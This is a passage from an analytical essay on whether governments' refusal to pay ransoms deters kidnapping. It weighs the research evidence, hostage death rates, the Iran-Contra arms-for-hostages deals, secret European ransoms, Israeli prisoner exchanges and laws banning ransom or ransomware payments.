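RAND's early research found little connection between how governments negotiated and whether kidnappings continued. Brazil made concessions, Uruguay didn't, and in Argentina companies paid while the government refused, yet kidnappings had declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s, most likely because the authorities had suppressed the groups responsible, often brutally. These findings led to some frank exchanges with Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, but the US no-concessions policy did not change.

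### Why the studies disagree

The totals for each nationality don't show how many people were at risk. Suppose one country refuses to pay and has 10,000 citizens in dangerous places, while another pays and has 5,000. If paying doubles the risk from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, kidnappers would take ten people from each. The totals would show no link between policy and kidnapping, even though paying doubled the risk. Jenkins recognises that Americans and Britons may top the list partly because so many of them are abroad. A few large incidents can also distort the totals. In Loertscher and Milton's data, one group took 22 Italians in a single incident in Niger.

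Brandt and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking at how each group's rate changed over time, but other things may have changed too. Jenkins notes that many of the later victims were held by al-Qaeda groups in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. Concessions and further kidnappings might also share a cause, because a well-organised group with a safe hiding place can both hold out for a ransom and take more hostages.

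The studies also reach different conclusions about whether kidnappers choose victims by nationality. In war zones, kidnappers often seize whoever is within reach, and criminal gangs sometimes sell their captives to terrorist groups. About 31 percent of the hostages in New America's database were American or British. A kidnapper who took Westerners at random would therefore usually get someone whose government was less strict about refusing concessions.

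If kidnappers don't choose victims by nationality, ransoms paid by other governments endanger Americans too, and American refusals help everyone a little without giving Americans any special protection. Comparing nationalities couldn't detect this benefit, even if refusal reduced the total number of kidnappings. Loertscher and Milton found little sign that groups target particular countries, though they allow that ransoms may encourage groups to expand their operations generally.

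Many kidnappers also want something the policy doesn't withhold, such as publicity, a shield against bombing, or concessions from another government. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, which argues that governments should pay, describes ransom as a "Plan B" for most terrorist kidnappers, who usually begin with political demands. Unidentified kidnappers carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans in the database. Most of them seem to have been criminals after money, who don't care whether it comes from a government or a family. The United States has generally left families and companies free to pay.

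Even a kidnapper who wants a government's money may not believe that it will refuse to pay. Some terrorists have thought that successful rescues were disguised deals, and the United States has at times broken its no-concessions policy. Remote tribal groups and lone individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out another 18 of the American kidnappings and probably didn't understand the policy at all.

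Researchers also have trouble finding out who paid, because governments deny paying ransoms and companies keep their negotiations private. If researchers misclassify some payers as refusers, any real difference between the groups will look smaller. *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?*, a study of kidnapping by insurgents, notes that many kidnappings also go unreported, especially in areas of armed conflict.

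The database records only about eight kidnappings of Americans a year. If these were independent events and the underlying risk never changed, yearly totals would still vary by chance from about 3 to 14, so a policy that prevented two kidnappings a year could easily go unnoticed.

Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it, though he admits his support for this is weak. Concessions could encourage kidnapping even if refusing did little to deter it, because some kidnappers may not care about concessions. Refusing would then deter only the additional kidnappers whom paying would attract. Brandt and colleagues accept that refusing has this limit. They expect terrorists to keep kidnapping Americans and Britons out of grievance and for attention, and claim only that paying would make things worse.

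Policing seems to deter kidnapping more than either policy does. Jenkins observes that Americans routinely pay ransoms in the United States, but kidnappers there usually go to prison. Ordinary kidnapping for ransom is less common there than in countries with weak law enforcement. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a police penalty deters a threatener even if the target always yields. Policing may work less well against people who are willing to die. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally didn't reduce kidnappings, because religious fundamentalists dominated the groups involved.

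### What refusing does to the hostages

The evidence is clearer about what happens after a kidnapping. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81 percent of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33 percent of their British hostages and 25 percent of their American hostages. In Syria, the Islamic State released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages, while none of its four American hostages survived. Across all the groups in New America's database, kidnappers murdered 90 Western hostages, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons.

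Loertscher and Milton found that jihadists killed 47 percent of their American hostages, compared with 12 percent of other Westerners. The U.S. no-concessions policy probably explains only part of this gap, because jihadists have been at war with the United States and often want revenge. But they are also hostile to France, and have released French hostages much more often than American ones. Jihadists killed 32 percent of their British hostages, while other kidnappers killed 6 percent. Jenkins thinks some of these other kidnappers wanted money and got it from private sources.

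A change of policy within one country would be better evidence than a comparison between countries. In 2010 a French raid failed to free Michel Germaneau, an aid worker held by al-Qaeda, and his captors murdered him. France then resolved to pay less often and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's database occurred after the raid. But at least five of the 12, including Germaneau's, were connected with actual or threatened raids, so they are partly evidence about the danger of rescue attempts. France also continued to pay some ransoms.

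More recent research supports the idea that concessions save hostages. In *Advancing the knowledge of the terrorist hostage dilemma*, Mertes (2022) analysed data on terrorist hostage-takings from recent decades and found that even partly meeting the kidnappers' demands was associated with fewer hostage deaths and a better chance of safe release. However, governments may concede more often to kidnappers who were already willing to bargain, which could explain some of the apparent benefit.

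A refusal policy may therefore reduce the number of kidnappings while making each one more deadly. For a rough comparison, suppose that paying would increase kidnappings by 87 percent, Brandt and colleagues' highest estimate, from 100 to 187. At the death rate for Americans held by jihadists, 47 of the 100 hostages would die under refusal. If paying reduced the death rate to 12 percent, the rate for other Westerners, about 22 of the 187 would die.

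But paying might not reduce the death rate that far, since it wouldn't make jihadists less hostile to Americans. If the rate fell only to 25 percent, paying and refusing would lead to about the same number of deaths. Preventing kidnappings matters more when the kidnappers rarely kill anyone, because refusing then has less effect on the death rate. These calculations are illustrations rather than forecasts, since they combine an estimate for terrorist kidnappings in general with death rates for jihadist groups alone.

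They also leave out the 87 additional people who would spend months or years in captivity if the government paid, and anyone killed in attacks the ransoms funded. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* discusses a study of West Africa that found some support for the claim that ransoms lead to more terrorism, but considers the study far from conclusive. The effect of withholding a ransom probably depends on the group. New America considers kidnapping Westerners a minor source of income for the Islamic State, while Jenkins describes ransoms as a principal source of funds for al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen.

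## Broken, secret and legally enforced pledges not to pay

Governments find it easy to announce hard-line policies on hostages but hard to follow them in a real case, as Jenkins remarks in HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life or Death Dramas*. The best-documented failure is an American one, which two official inquiries reconstructed deal by deal.

### Reagan's pledge and the arms sales to Iran

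In June 1985 members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah hijacked TWA flight 847. They killed an American Navy diver and held 39 men, demanding that Israel free 766 Lebanese prisoners. On 18 June President Ronald Reagan told reporters that the United States would never make concessions to terrorists or ask other governments to do so. If the hijackers were rewarded, he said, "that gang would be out next week for another try". A reporter asked what he would do if his wife or child were on the plane. He answered that he would still have to think of everyone's safety (Reagan Library, *Trans World Airlines Hijacking Incident*, 1985). His text for 30 June reads, "We make no concessions; we make no deals" (Reagan Library, 1985).

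Kidnappers in Beirut had seized seven other Americans since March 1984. The Tower Commission (1987), which Reagan set up to investigate the affair, reported that intelligence pointed to Hezbollah, a group with ties to Iran's government. Iran was at war with Iraq and badly wanted American missiles, but the United States had an arms embargo against it. In August an Israeli official proposed that Israel send Iran 100 TOW anti-tank missiles in return for the release of all the hostages, and buy replacements from the United States. The first missiles reached Iran within eleven weeks of Reagan's news conference.

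The table shows what followed. It combines the findings of the Tower Commission and the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1988). The two sets of findings differ slightly on dates and numbers.

| Date | What Iran received | Hostages the Americans expected | Hostages freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 1985 | 504 TOW missiles | Most or all | 1 |
| November 1985 | 18 HAWK anti-aircraft missiles | All | 0 |
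| February 1986 | 1,000 TOW missiles | All | 0 |
| May–August 1986 | HAWK spare parts | All | 1 |
| October 1986 | 500 TOW missiles | One, perhaps two | 1 |

Iran paid for most of these weapons, so the concession was the chance to buy them. In December 1985 Oliver North, the White House aide who ran the operation, proposed trading 3,300 TOWs and 50 HAWKs for five Americans and a Frenchman. The Los Angeles Times' *North Estimated Each Hostage Was Worth 550 TOW Missiles* (1987) valued this at about $5.7 million in weapons per hostage. Iran eventually received 668 TOWs for each hostage who came home, plus the HAWK equipment.

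The Americans also broke the smaller commitments they had made within the deals. In November 1985 no aircraft was supposed to land in Iran until all the hostages had reached the American embassy in Beirut, but the missiles arrived first and no hostages were freed. The plan for 1986 was to stop after 1,000 TOW missiles if the kidnappers still held anyone, but the sales continued even though they did. In May Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, flew to Tehran and demanded everyone's release. He rejected an offer to free two hostages immediately and two later, and vowed to withhold the remaining spare parts until all of them were free. When the kidnappers released one man in July, the Americans sent the parts. An Iranian negotiator could reasonably conclude from this record that American conditions could be bargained down.

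In September and October 1986, kidnappers in Lebanon seized three more Americans, as many as the deals had freed. An Iranian intermediary who came to Washington for talks acknowledged that Iran had played a part in one of these kidnappings. The Tower Commission concluded that the trades "could not help but create an incentive for further hostage-taking". Three kidnappings alone can't establish that, because, as Jenkins notes, Lebanese kidnappers also wanted Kuwait to free their comrades and used hostages as protection against American retaliation. But the intermediary's admission suggests that at least some of the people trading hostages could also have more people kidnapped.

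Reagan seems to have broken his pledge mainly because he couldn't stop thinking about the hostages. McFarlane said the president asked about them almost every day. Secrecy also shut out officials who might have held him to his word. The White House often excluded the secretaries of state and defence, who objected repeatedly, and it told Congress nothing. The committees thought their colleagues on the intelligence committees would probably have objected too.

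Secrecy also gave the people running the sales their own reasons to continue. About $3.8 million of the sales' $16.1 million profit went to Nicaraguan rebels, although Congress had restricted government funding for them. North called the prospect of raising this money "an attractive incentive" to continue, even after he had begun to doubt that all the hostages would come home.

### European ransoms

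In June 2013 the leaders of the G8, a group of eight large economies, rejected paying ransoms to terrorists. In January 2014 UN Security Council Resolution 2133 called on states to prevent terrorists from benefiting from ransoms or political concessions. Neither the G8 statement nor the resolution set up a way to find out who was paying.

Six months later a New York Times investigation reported that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had received at least $125 million in ransoms since 2008, including $66 million in 2013, the year of the G8 pledge. Some of the 2013 money may have come before the pledge that June. According to the excerpt in the Atlantic Council's *Paying Ransoms, Europe Bankrolls Qaeda Terror*, almost all the money came from European governments, which used intermediaries and sometimes disguised payments as development aid. US Treasury figures suggested a higher total of about $165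 million.

The Washington Times (2014) reported that France, Germany, Italy, Austria and Switzerland all denied paying ransoms. The first three had joined the G8 pledge. French media reported that France paid 20 million euros for four employees of a nuclear company, whom an al-Qaeda affiliate freed in October 2013, four months after the pledge. The French government denied that too. Because of these denials, the exact sums are uncertain, but Campbell, in *The U.S. Government Will Not Pay Ransom*, also finds plenty of evidence that European governments give in to public pressure and pay.

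In 2009 al-Qaeda's North African branch was holding a Briton, Edwin Dyer, together with a Swiss couple and a German. Britain refused to pay, and the kidnappers killed Dyer. They freed the others after their governments paid a total of $10.7 million, according to Newser's *How Europe Nations Fund Half of al-Qaeda's Budget*, which summarises the investigation. That year Swiss lawmakers added a line to the national budget for humanitarian aid, which the Times described as code for ransom money.

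### Who secrecy deceives

A government can hide a concession from voters and allies, but not from the kidnappers who received it. In October 1986 leaflets about McFarlane's visit circulated in Tehran, and a small Hezbollah newspaper in Lebanon printed the story. The American public learned of it only a couple of weeks later, after a Beirut magazine published it on 3 November. Three days after that, Reagan said the reports had "no foundation". He then admitted selling the arms but denied trading them for hostages, and in March 1987 he conceded that the policy had deteriorated into such a trade.

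A group that receives a secret ransom comes to expect more ransoms, and it has just shown that it can capture people. The payment doesn't change the expectations of the public, who were not potential kidnappers.

Kidnappers seem to have learned from the European ransoms. A leader of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula called kidnapping "a profitable trade". The reporter behind the Times investigation said in a radio interview published by WFDD that members of these groups had told her they preferred French and Spanish hostages. The totals for each nationality don't clearly reflect this preference, but the fact that kidnappers expressed it suggests they had noticed who pays.

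Secret payments also make honest refusals harder to believe. If half the governments that say they never pay are lying, a kidnapper who can't tell them apart has reason to target them all. The honest ones then face kidnappings they could have deterred if the others had admitted paying. An honest government can show that it won't pay by letting hostages die, as Britain did with Dyer.

A secret concession might leave deterrence intact if the recipient could never kidnap again and told nobody. Some ordinary kidnappings in the United States come close to meeting these conditions. Families often pay with help from the FBI, which uses what it learns from the exchange to catch the kidnappers, as Jenkins explains in RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014).

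Keeping a concession secret is much harder when the recipient is an organisation that remains free. If each deal has a 10 percent chance of becoming known to other groups, then after seven deals it is more likely than not that at least one has become known. The recipient may have its own reasons to reveal the deal, or may threaten to reveal it unless the government concedes more. A government can use an intermediary so that the kidnappers think a family or company paid. This may preserve the government's reputation, but the kidnappers still learn that taking such hostages is profitable.

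Keeping negotiations quiet can still be useful, even if hiding their outcome isn't. A former French hostage recalled that some of his captors wanted to release him and a colleague after deciding they were journalists, not spies. Others saw the mass protests in France, concluded that the two were valuable, and raised the price. The story comes from a book by Joel Simon, a press freedom campaigner. Gilbert (2019) reviews the book in *‘No Concessions’?* and recommends less publicity for this reason.

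### Israel's open exchanges

Israel has made its largest concessions openly. In May 1985 it freed 1,150 prisoners for three soldiers held by a Palestinian group under Ahmed Jibril, or about 383 prisoners per soldier. In October 2011 it freed 1,027 for one soldier, Gilad Shalit, whom the Palestinian group Hamas had held for more than five years.

One of the prisoners Israel freed for Shalit was Yahya Sinwar, who later led Hamas in Gaza and planned the attack of 7 October 2023, in which attackers took about 250 hostages. In a truce that November, Israel freed three prisoners for each Israeli hostage. In early 2025 it freed nearly 2,000 prisoners in return for 33 Israeli hostages, eight of them dead. In October 2025, Hamas released the last 20 living hostages, and Israel freed about 250 long-serving prisoners and about 1,700 people it had detained in Gaza.

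These exchanges fit the claim that concessions encourage hostage-taking, since Hamas had good reason to expect that it could trade captives for prisoners. But the attack had other aims too, and Israel gave up more than prisoners in the later exchanges because they were part of ceasefires. Israel's reputation for making such deals also reassures its conscripts and their parents that the state will go to great lengths to get captured soldiers back. After the Shalit exchange, a committee under Meir Shamgar, a former president of the Supreme Court, recommended stricter limits on future deals, but Israel never made them binding.

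Israel's conduct during the TWA hijacking was more ambiguous. It had begun releasing its Lebanese prisoners before the hijackers demanded them. On 18 June Reagan said that continuing the releases would now, in effect, be giving in to terrorists. By 28 June he was instead stressing that Israel "had always intended to release them", as quoted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Ronald Reagan Administration* (1985). According to Jenkins, Israel released some prisoners during the crisis and 700 more after it ended, while denying any connection.

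If Israel would have released the prisoners on the same dates anyway, the hijackers gained nothing by demanding their release. If the hijacking sped up the releases, they were a concession. Outsiders had no way to tell which was true, and other potential hijackers could easily conclude that the hijacking had worked.

### Pledges with exceptions

A government can also keep its pledge by narrowing what it covers. Gilbert identifies four exceptions in American practice:

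- It bargains with states that detain Americans. In 2016 Iran freed the journalist Jason Rezaian and others as part of a wider deal, in which the United States released several Iranian prisoners and agreed to pay $1.7 billion to settle an old debt.
- It bargains for soldiers. In 2014 it exchanged five Taliban prisoners for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl.
- It tolerates payments by others. The FBI reportedly helped the family of the hostage Warren Weinstein to pay al-Qaeda through a Pakistani middleman.
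- It allows ransoms to kidnappers whom it hasn't designated as foreign terrorist organisations.

What remains is a promise not to give the government's own money to a designated terrorist group in exchange for a civilian.

Jenkins defends the Bergdahl exchange as consistent with American policy. Armies have long exchanged prisoners, and returning five men doesn't finance further attacks as a ransom would. He thinks the United States would have rejected a demand for cash outright. This is a good argument if the purpose is to cut off terrorists' funds. But deterrence depends on how much the captors value what they get, and a group at war may value five experienced leaders more than cash. Jenkins grants that exchanges might reward enemies for capturing soldiers.

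Payments by others undermine deterrence in the same way. Suppose the government concedes 10 percent of the time, and when it refuses, a relative, employer or friendly state pays 40 percent of the time. The kidnapper then succeeds 46 percent of the time, which is enough to make kidnapping worthwhile in the running example.

A pledge with exceptions can still be useful. A government that openly exchanges captured soldiers but reliably refuses to pay for civilians may be more believable than one that claims never to concede anything. But the more clearly a government defines its exceptions, the more easily kidnappers can choose hostages who fall within them.

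In 2015 President Barack Obama issued a directive that kept the ban on concessions to hostage-takers but allowed the government to communicate with them and to help families do so. Jenkins notes that American officials had long disagreed about whether "no concessions" also meant no negotiations, or even no communication.

The argument for refusing to pay doesn't apply to talking. A kidnapper who gets only a conversation gains little, and the government may learn where the hostage is or persuade the kidnapper that no ransom is coming. According to Gilbert, a new interagency team, the Hostage Recovery Fusion Cell, had recovered more than 200 hostages by early 2019. But the team also helps people pay ransoms to criminals, so this total doesn't show how well talking works when nobody pays.

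### Laws against paying

If officials and families can't be trusted to refuse, a law might take the choice away. The old English law against paying tribute to pirates had the same purpose. Under a 1991 law, Italian prosecutors must freeze the assets of a kidnap victim's close relatives so that they can't raise a ransom.

Kidnappings for ransom became rare in Italy, but it is hard to say how much the asset freeze contributed, because they had been declining since the late 1970s and the police had become better at catching kidnappers. The freeze also gave families a reason to hide the crime, since under such measures, as Gilbert describes them, the authorities lock a family's assets if it reports the kidnapping. Some families told no one in authority, borrowed from friends and paid the ransom.

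Suppose the freeze prevents payment in every case that reaches the police, and every other family pays. With the payoffs in the running example, kidnapping stops being worthwhile only if more than two thirds of families go to the police. If fewer do, the law fails to deter kidnappers and also deprives the police of information that could help catch them.

Colombia went further in January 1993 with a law that made it a crime to help pay a ransom. That November, the Constitutional Court struck down the main prohibitions. It held that the state can't punish people for acting to save a life, or require them to sacrifice a relative for the general good. The ban had lasted less than a year, too short to show whether it would have deterred anyone.

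American law forbids giving material support to foreign terrorist organisations, and this could include paying ransoms. Officials warned at least two families of hostages held by the Islamic State that they might face prosecution. But the United States has never prosecuted anyone for paying a ransom, and in 2015 the government said it wouldn't prosecute families. Jenkins notes that some newspapers reported this as a change of policy, though the Justice Department said it had never considered such prosecutions. If the law won't be enforced against families, it probably does little to convince kidnappers that families won't pay.

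Fines would have to be very large to stop a family from paying. In the running example, the penalty must exceed 6 if the authorities detect every payment, and 24 if they detect only one in four. Many parents would accept any penalty to save a child. Jenkins argues that a ban would expose families to prosecution for "doing what they will desperately try to do anyway".

Bans may be easier to enforce against organisations. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2021 North Carolina banned state agencies and local governments from paying ransomware attackers or even communicating with them, and Florida banned such payments in 2022. Public bodies have budgets and auditors, which makes it harder, though still possible, for them to hide a ransom. Journalists found in 2019 that some American data-recovery firms had paid attackers while letting clients believe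 the firms had unlocked the files themselves.

In January 2025 the British government proposed a similar ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Other organisations would have to tell the authorities before paying. Nearly three quarters of respondents to a consultation supported the ban, and in July 2025 the government said it would go ahead, though the ban requires legislation.

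These laws face a problem that kidnapping bans don't, because an attacker loses almost nothing by leaving files locked. If a successful attack brings in 4 and a failed one loses the attacker 0.1, attacks are worthwhile as long as more than about one victim in 40 pays. Attackers also often break into whatever system has a weakness and learn whose it is afterwards, so a ban limited to public bodies would do little to protect those bodies while private companies still paid. Attackers who choose their victims might leave public bodies alone and concentrate on companies, as the Argentine guerrillas did when the government refused to pay.

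The victims of attacks that the law fails to deter suffer most of the harm. A hospital barred from paying may have to cancel operations for weeks so that other hospitals will be safer in future. If everyone benefits from the refusal, there is a good case for sharing the cost, for example through public money for backups and emergency repairs. That would answer much of the objection for a town council that has lost its records, but much less of it for a hostage's family.

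### If others could inspect the policy

Many of these failures depended on features of human institutions. The people who announce a government's pledge may not handle the next kidnapping, and those who do may have other goals, as North did. Even the person who makes the pledge may feel differently after meeting the hostages' families. Kidnappers therefore have to judge a government by its record, and secret payments make that record unreliable.

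An agent whose whole policy others could inspect, like one of Parfit's transparent people, couldn't promise to refuse while secretly planning to pay, because a threatener would see the plan before making a threat. The agent wouldn't need to let anyone die to prove it was serious, and one bad decision by a predecessor wouldn't damage its credibility.

The inspection would have to cover everything that determines what the agent does. Someone who examined only official American policy in 1985 would have found a firm refusal, while a few people in the White House were working out the policy that mattered. An agent that delegates to others could have the same problem. Threateners could also study an inspectable policy for exceptions and would find them more reliably than kidnappers do now. Inspecting the agent also wouldn't reveal whether someone else would pay on its behalf, as families, employers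 and friendly governments have often done for hostages.
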